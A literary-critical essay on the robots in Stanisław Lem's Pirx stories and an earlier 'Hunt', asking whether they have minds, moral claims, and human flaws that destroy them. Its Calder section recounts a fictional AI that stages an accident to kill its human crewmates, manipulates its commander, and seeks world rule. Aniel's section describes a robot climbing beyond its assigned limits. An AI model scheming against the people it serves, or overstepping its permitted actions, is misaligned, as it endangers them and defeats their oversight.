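Pirx's shot tells us little about his character, because nearly anyone in his place would have fired. His shame tells us more, and it fits the view in SF Encyclopedia that "ethical and aesthetic insight" redeems Lem's heroes, rather than hardware or power. Pirx survives because he has a weapon and uses it in time, but he is also the hunter who wonders what the robot was thinking.

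This gives Pirx a reason to treat robots decently, but the reason depends on his own character. Oramus goes further, saying that Pirx's "gentle humanity" makes him respect robots' rights. But a robot would have any such right no matter how good or bad the man with the gun is, so the right can't come from Pirx's character.

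## Other robots in Lem's fiction compared with the Setaur

Pirx feels guilty about another robot besides the Setaur. In "Terminus", set early in his career, he has an old repair robot scrapped, and he still feels uneasy about it in "The Accident". He also meets two more advanced robots, one of which dies on a mountain while the other tries to kill him. Before "The Hunt", Lem had probably written a different hunting story, without Pirx, in which the hunted robot is the hero.

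### Terminus

The young Pirx has to carry cargo to Mars in an old ship with a leaking reactor. As Oramus retells the story, the ship was once a famous transporter. After an accident in space, the surviving crew drifted in separate, half-wrecked compartments and banged Morse code on the pipes to talk to one another until their oxygen ran out. The wreck drifted for sixteen years. The only "survivor" was Terminus, a simple automaton that patches leaks.

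In an excerpt on Lem.pl, Pirx is floating through the ship when he hears hammering on a pipe and realizes that it is Morse code. According to the messages, a man called Pratt is running out of oxygen, and another, Momssen, doesn't answer. Pirx follows the pipe to the reactor, where Terminus is slapping cement onto the shielding, and the blows of its hands are tapping out the messages. When he asks what it is signaling, it replies that it is repairing a leak of four-tenths of a roentgen per hour. He asks again, and it says "Not understand" and asks if it may carry on. Pirx then asks where Pratt is. Terminus says "Don't know" while its hands tap out that Pratt doesn't answer.

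Terminus had already tapped out the words of that last message before Pirx opened the door, so it was probably repeating itself, though the message sounds like a reply. Oramus thinks the robot has something like post-traumatic stress, and compares it with patients of Freud's whose dreams kept taking them back to the accident that had made them ill. Pirx, in his anger, calls the robot "an iron madman".

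The Morse messages Terminus repeats are strong evidence of the dead crew's minds, but they don't show that the robot is traumatized, since a tape recorder could repeat them just as faithfully. The one sign of distress is ambiguous. The rhythm becomes frantic as Terminus hammers out Momssen's name, but the robot may have copied that rhythm from the man who first sent the message. Its failure to understand Pirx's question doesn't rule out trauma, because traumatized people can't always explain what they are doing.

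Terminus could still patch leaks when Pirx had it scrapped, and Oramus mentions no danger to anyone. The hunters had a much better reason to destroy the Setaur, which may be why the memory of scrapping Terminus bothers Pirx. Mazurkiewicz (2008), in *Oryginalność zwielokrotniona* ("Originality Multiplied"), quotes a passage from "The Accident" in which Pirx's conscience about such machines has not been quite clean, possibly since he commanded the *Coriolanus*, the ship on which Terminus worked.

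Such links between the Pirx stories are extremely rare. Dajnowski (2010), in *„Wyciągnięta otwarcie ręka”* ("The Open Hand Held Out"), points out that a real Pirx would have to live for several generations to take part in both "The Hunt" and "The Accident". Lem cared little about continuity, so he presumably had a reason for letting Pirx remember this robot.

### Aniel

Aniel, the robot in "The Accident", takes its name from the Polish for "nonlinear automaton". "Nonlinear" is Lem's word for robots so complex that nobody can fully predict what they will do. Aniel spends about fifty days taking measurements on a distant planet with Pirx and two other men. The men are bored and quarrelsome, and the rules forbid them to climb the mountains on the horizon.

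Pirx likes Aniel more than he likes his colleagues. One night, half asleep, he imagines joining the robots in a revolt against their masters, and when he is awake he is ashamed of being so childish. But he seriously objects to engineers building intelligent machines and then fitting them with blocks that stunt their inner development, which he calls "a very clever but none the less nasty trick".

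In the last hours of the expedition, Aniel leaves to take routine measurements and doesn't return. The men set out before dawn and follow its trail to the foot of a ridge. Pirx climbs the rock face along the robot's route, and the men eventually find its smashed body. Pirx concludes that Aniel climbed to test itself. He thinks that designing it to solve hard problems was much the same as designing it to play games, and that the climb was a game for the highest stakes.

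Dajnowski argues that Pirx reaches this conclusion with his body more than by deduction. Aniel weighs a quarter of a ton and has hydraulic muscles, but it has human proportions, so Pirx can reach the same ledges and cracks. As he climbs, he has to make the same moves Aniel made, though he has a rope and Aniel had no climbing equipment.

Pirx repeats Aniel's climb and learns that the robot got past overhangs and awkward traverses, which takes a long series of competent moves. A robot that had simply broken down would hardly have managed that. Aniel's job doesn't explain the climb either, since it was supposed to take its measurements at the foot of the ridge. Aniel very probably climbed on purpose. Pirx never gets evidence this good about the Setaur, because he can't repeat its last actions.

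Aniel's motive is less certain. Pirx is a climber who has spent weeks looking at mountains he isn't allowed to climb, and the rock face feels to him like an invitation, so he unsurprisingly sees the same longing in Aniel. The robot might instead have wanted a better view for its measurements and misjudged the risk. Dajnowski notes that Pirx's explanation is unacceptable by the standards of the engineers who build such robots and matters only to Pirx.

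### Calder

In "The Inquest" a space corporation hires Pirx to test a mixed crew. Some of its members are nonlinears that look exactly like people, because passengers wouldn't accept pilots who didn't, and Pirx has to assess everyone without knowing who is who. (Readers may also find the story under the titles "The Trial" and "Dissertation". Marek Piestrak filmed it in 1978 as *Pilot Pirx's Test*.)

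One of the nonlinears, Calder, arranges an accident that would kill the humans but let the robots save the ship, proving that space travel can't do without robots. According to Jarzębski and Culture.pl, Calder also wants to rule the world. The plan requires Pirx to give an order at the critical moment, but he doesn't know what to say, so he says nothing. Calder has to improvise and makes mistakes that destroy it, and the human pilots fly home.

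Calder's agency is much easier to establish than the Setaur's, because arranging an accident takes more than reflex, and this one could work only if Calder predicted what Pirx would do. It took the intentional stance towards Pirx, expecting a commander to give an order in an emergency. In his 1977 essay, Jarzębski explains that Calder loses because it "cannot understand irrational action". To the nonlinears, people seem schizophrenic because they can pursue several contradictory aims at once.

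Calder also sends Pirx an anonymous letter full of contempt for human irrationality. Pirx finds it cold and mean, but then wonders whether that is Calder's fault. He blames the designers, who forced robots to imitate a human body that evolution had produced. He suspects that Calder hates them, whatever it tells itself, and thinks that he would too.

So Pirx can put himself in the place of a robot that wants him dead, and he understands it quite well without coming to like it. He comes to understand and pity the Setaur at almost the same time, which makes the two responses easy to confuse.

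### The robot in the earlier "Hunt"

Lem's earlier story, also called "The Hunt", is told from the robot's point of view, so readers have no doubt that it has a mind. People built the robot to be hunted for sport and gave it fear and cunning to make the chase more exciting. A girl seems to help it escape, then betrays it.

The story remained unknown for decades, mainly because of its title. Lem used to burn manuscripts he disliked, but this one survived. His secretary, Wojciech Zemek, assumed from the title that it was the Pirx story and filed it away. He discovered the mistake only when he reread the typescript. Przekrój published the story in December 2018 and calls it the only finished and edited text that Lem never chose to publish. MIT Press later included Antonia Lloyd-Jones's English translation in the collection *The Truth and Other Stories*. Publishers Weekly's review of the book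 praises the suspense of the chase.

The literary scholar Stanisław Bereś, who introduced the story in Przekrój, thinks Lem wrote it in the second half of the 1950s. He suggests that Lem put it aside partly because it revealed too much about himself, and then forgot it after writing a "newer, more interesting version" with Pirx.

Bereś believes it revealed Lem's experience of the German occupation of Lwów. During the pogrom there in the summer of 1941, a mob attacked Lem and dragged him to the Brygidki prison, where it was murdering Jews. Several thousand people died. Bereś says that Lem never spoke about what he went through, and that the only account of how he survived comes from a fictional character, Dr. Rappaport in *His Master's Voice*. Bereś connects the fleeing robot with a photograph from the pogrom, in which a bleeding Jewish woman in a torn dress runs from youths with sticks. On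 this reading, the story is about a thinking, feeling being that knows others have marked it for death and runs without hope of escape.

Bereś also finds the Holocaust disguised in other books by Lem, for example in the mass killing of the planet's inhabitants in *Eden* and the selection of robots in *Return from the Stars*. Caleb Crain wrote a *New Yorker* article on how surviving the Holocaust shaped Lem's science fiction. His sources, which he lists in Steamthing's *Notebook* (2022), include a book on the subject by Agnieszka Gajewska. Crain knows of only one essay, published in 1984, in which Lem explicitly mentioned being Jewish.

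Lem's silence makes the theory plausible but hard to test. If he disguised his memories so well that few people could recognize them, almost any chase in his fiction might count as an example. Bereś himself ends by asking whether Lem was reliving his own past or wondering what would become of robots. Still, the case is fairly strong for this story, since its victim has done nothing and its pursuers enjoy themselves.

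This reading is weaker for the Pirx story, and Bereś doesn't apply it there. Lem's wartime experience may help to explain why Pirx comes to see the Setaur as a hounded man whom it is shameful to kill, since a writer who had once been hunted might well have wanted a hunter to feel that. But it explains the robot poorly. The Setaur has a laser and fires at whatever moves, while the Jews of Lwów were not attacking anybody. Reading the Setaur as a disguised victim of the pogrom would suggest that the mob had something to fear, which Lem can hardly have intended.

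### Do human traits destroy Lem's robots?

In his afterword to the Pirx stories, as Oramus summarizes it, Jarzębski argues that a trace of flawed humanity destroys each of the robots Pirx meets. Terminus is scrapped because of its trauma, the Setaur hesitates, Aniel likes taking risks, and Calder is proud and contemptuous.

Aniel fits the argument best. A robot with no taste for risk would have taken its measurements and returned, and nobody else contributed to Aniel's death. But even in this case, the argument depends on Pirx having guessed the robot's motive correctly.

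The Setaur fits this pattern only in part. Its pause gave Pirx his chance, but the hunters had set out to destroy it long before then because a meteorite had made it dangerous, and they would presumably have kept trying if it hadn't paused. The pause also wasn't a human trait if the Setaur was only searching slowly for another target.

It isn't clear whether Terminus is scrapped because of its own humanity or that of the people who hear it. If it is merely replaying the messages, it has no trauma, and people scrap it because they can't bear to listen.

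Calder is the hardest case, partly because Jarzębski himself had written in 1977 that it lost because it was too logical and lacked the human trait of flexibility. The two accounts can be reconciled, since Calder made its plan out of pride, and the plan failed because Calder was too rigid. But if being too human and not being human enough can both destroy a robot, the pattern doesn't predict much.

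The crew also includes a second nonlinear, Burns, which knows that robots lack intuition and is modest about it. Its modesty helps Pirx defeat Calder. Modesty is as human as pride, yet Oramus doesn't suggest that it harmed Burns. The thesis works better if "human" means only "having human weaknesses". Pirx comes close to that definition in "The Inquest", when he reflects that our humanity is "the sum of our faults and defects". But the thesis is then not very surprising, because faults can be expected to get robots into trouble.

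Hesitation is a fault that kills the Setaur but saves Pirx's life in "The Inquest." In that story, Calder needs an order from Pirx, so Pirx's silence ruins the robot's plan. In "The Hunt," Pirx needs only a moment to shoot, and the Setaur's hesitation gives him one. Jarzębski came close to this point in 1977 when he said Lem was looking for a place where human weakness would no longer be a defect, which Pirx finds but the Setaur doesn't.

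The robot in the earlier "Hunt" both supports and undermines the thesis. It trusts the girl, and she betrays it. If Pirx and Jarzębski are right about the Setaur, both robots mistook a human for an ally. But fear and cunning are human traits too, and they keep the earlier robot alive for a time. It dies because people built it to be killed. People also scrap Terminus and shoot the Setaur, which explains the end of those robots more simply than any human trait in them does.

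The thesis also fails to account for Calder, which has the clearest purposes of any robot Pirx meets but the weakest claim to sympathy. Because Calder acts on purposes of its own, it is responsible for what it does. Pirx can reasonably resent it, as he would resent a man who tried to kill the crew, and he has no reason to be ashamed of its destruction, which it brought on itself. But Terminus troubles him for years, even though it may not have acted for a purpose of its own.

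Calder might still have some moral claim on people. Even a would-be murderer can be treated cruelly, and if Calder has feelings, its designers may have wronged it by making it what it is. Pirx half admits this when he says that he would hate them too. Whether they wronged it depends on what they did and whether it can suffer as a result. Its skill at planning a murder would matter only as evidence that it is a being that can be wronged.
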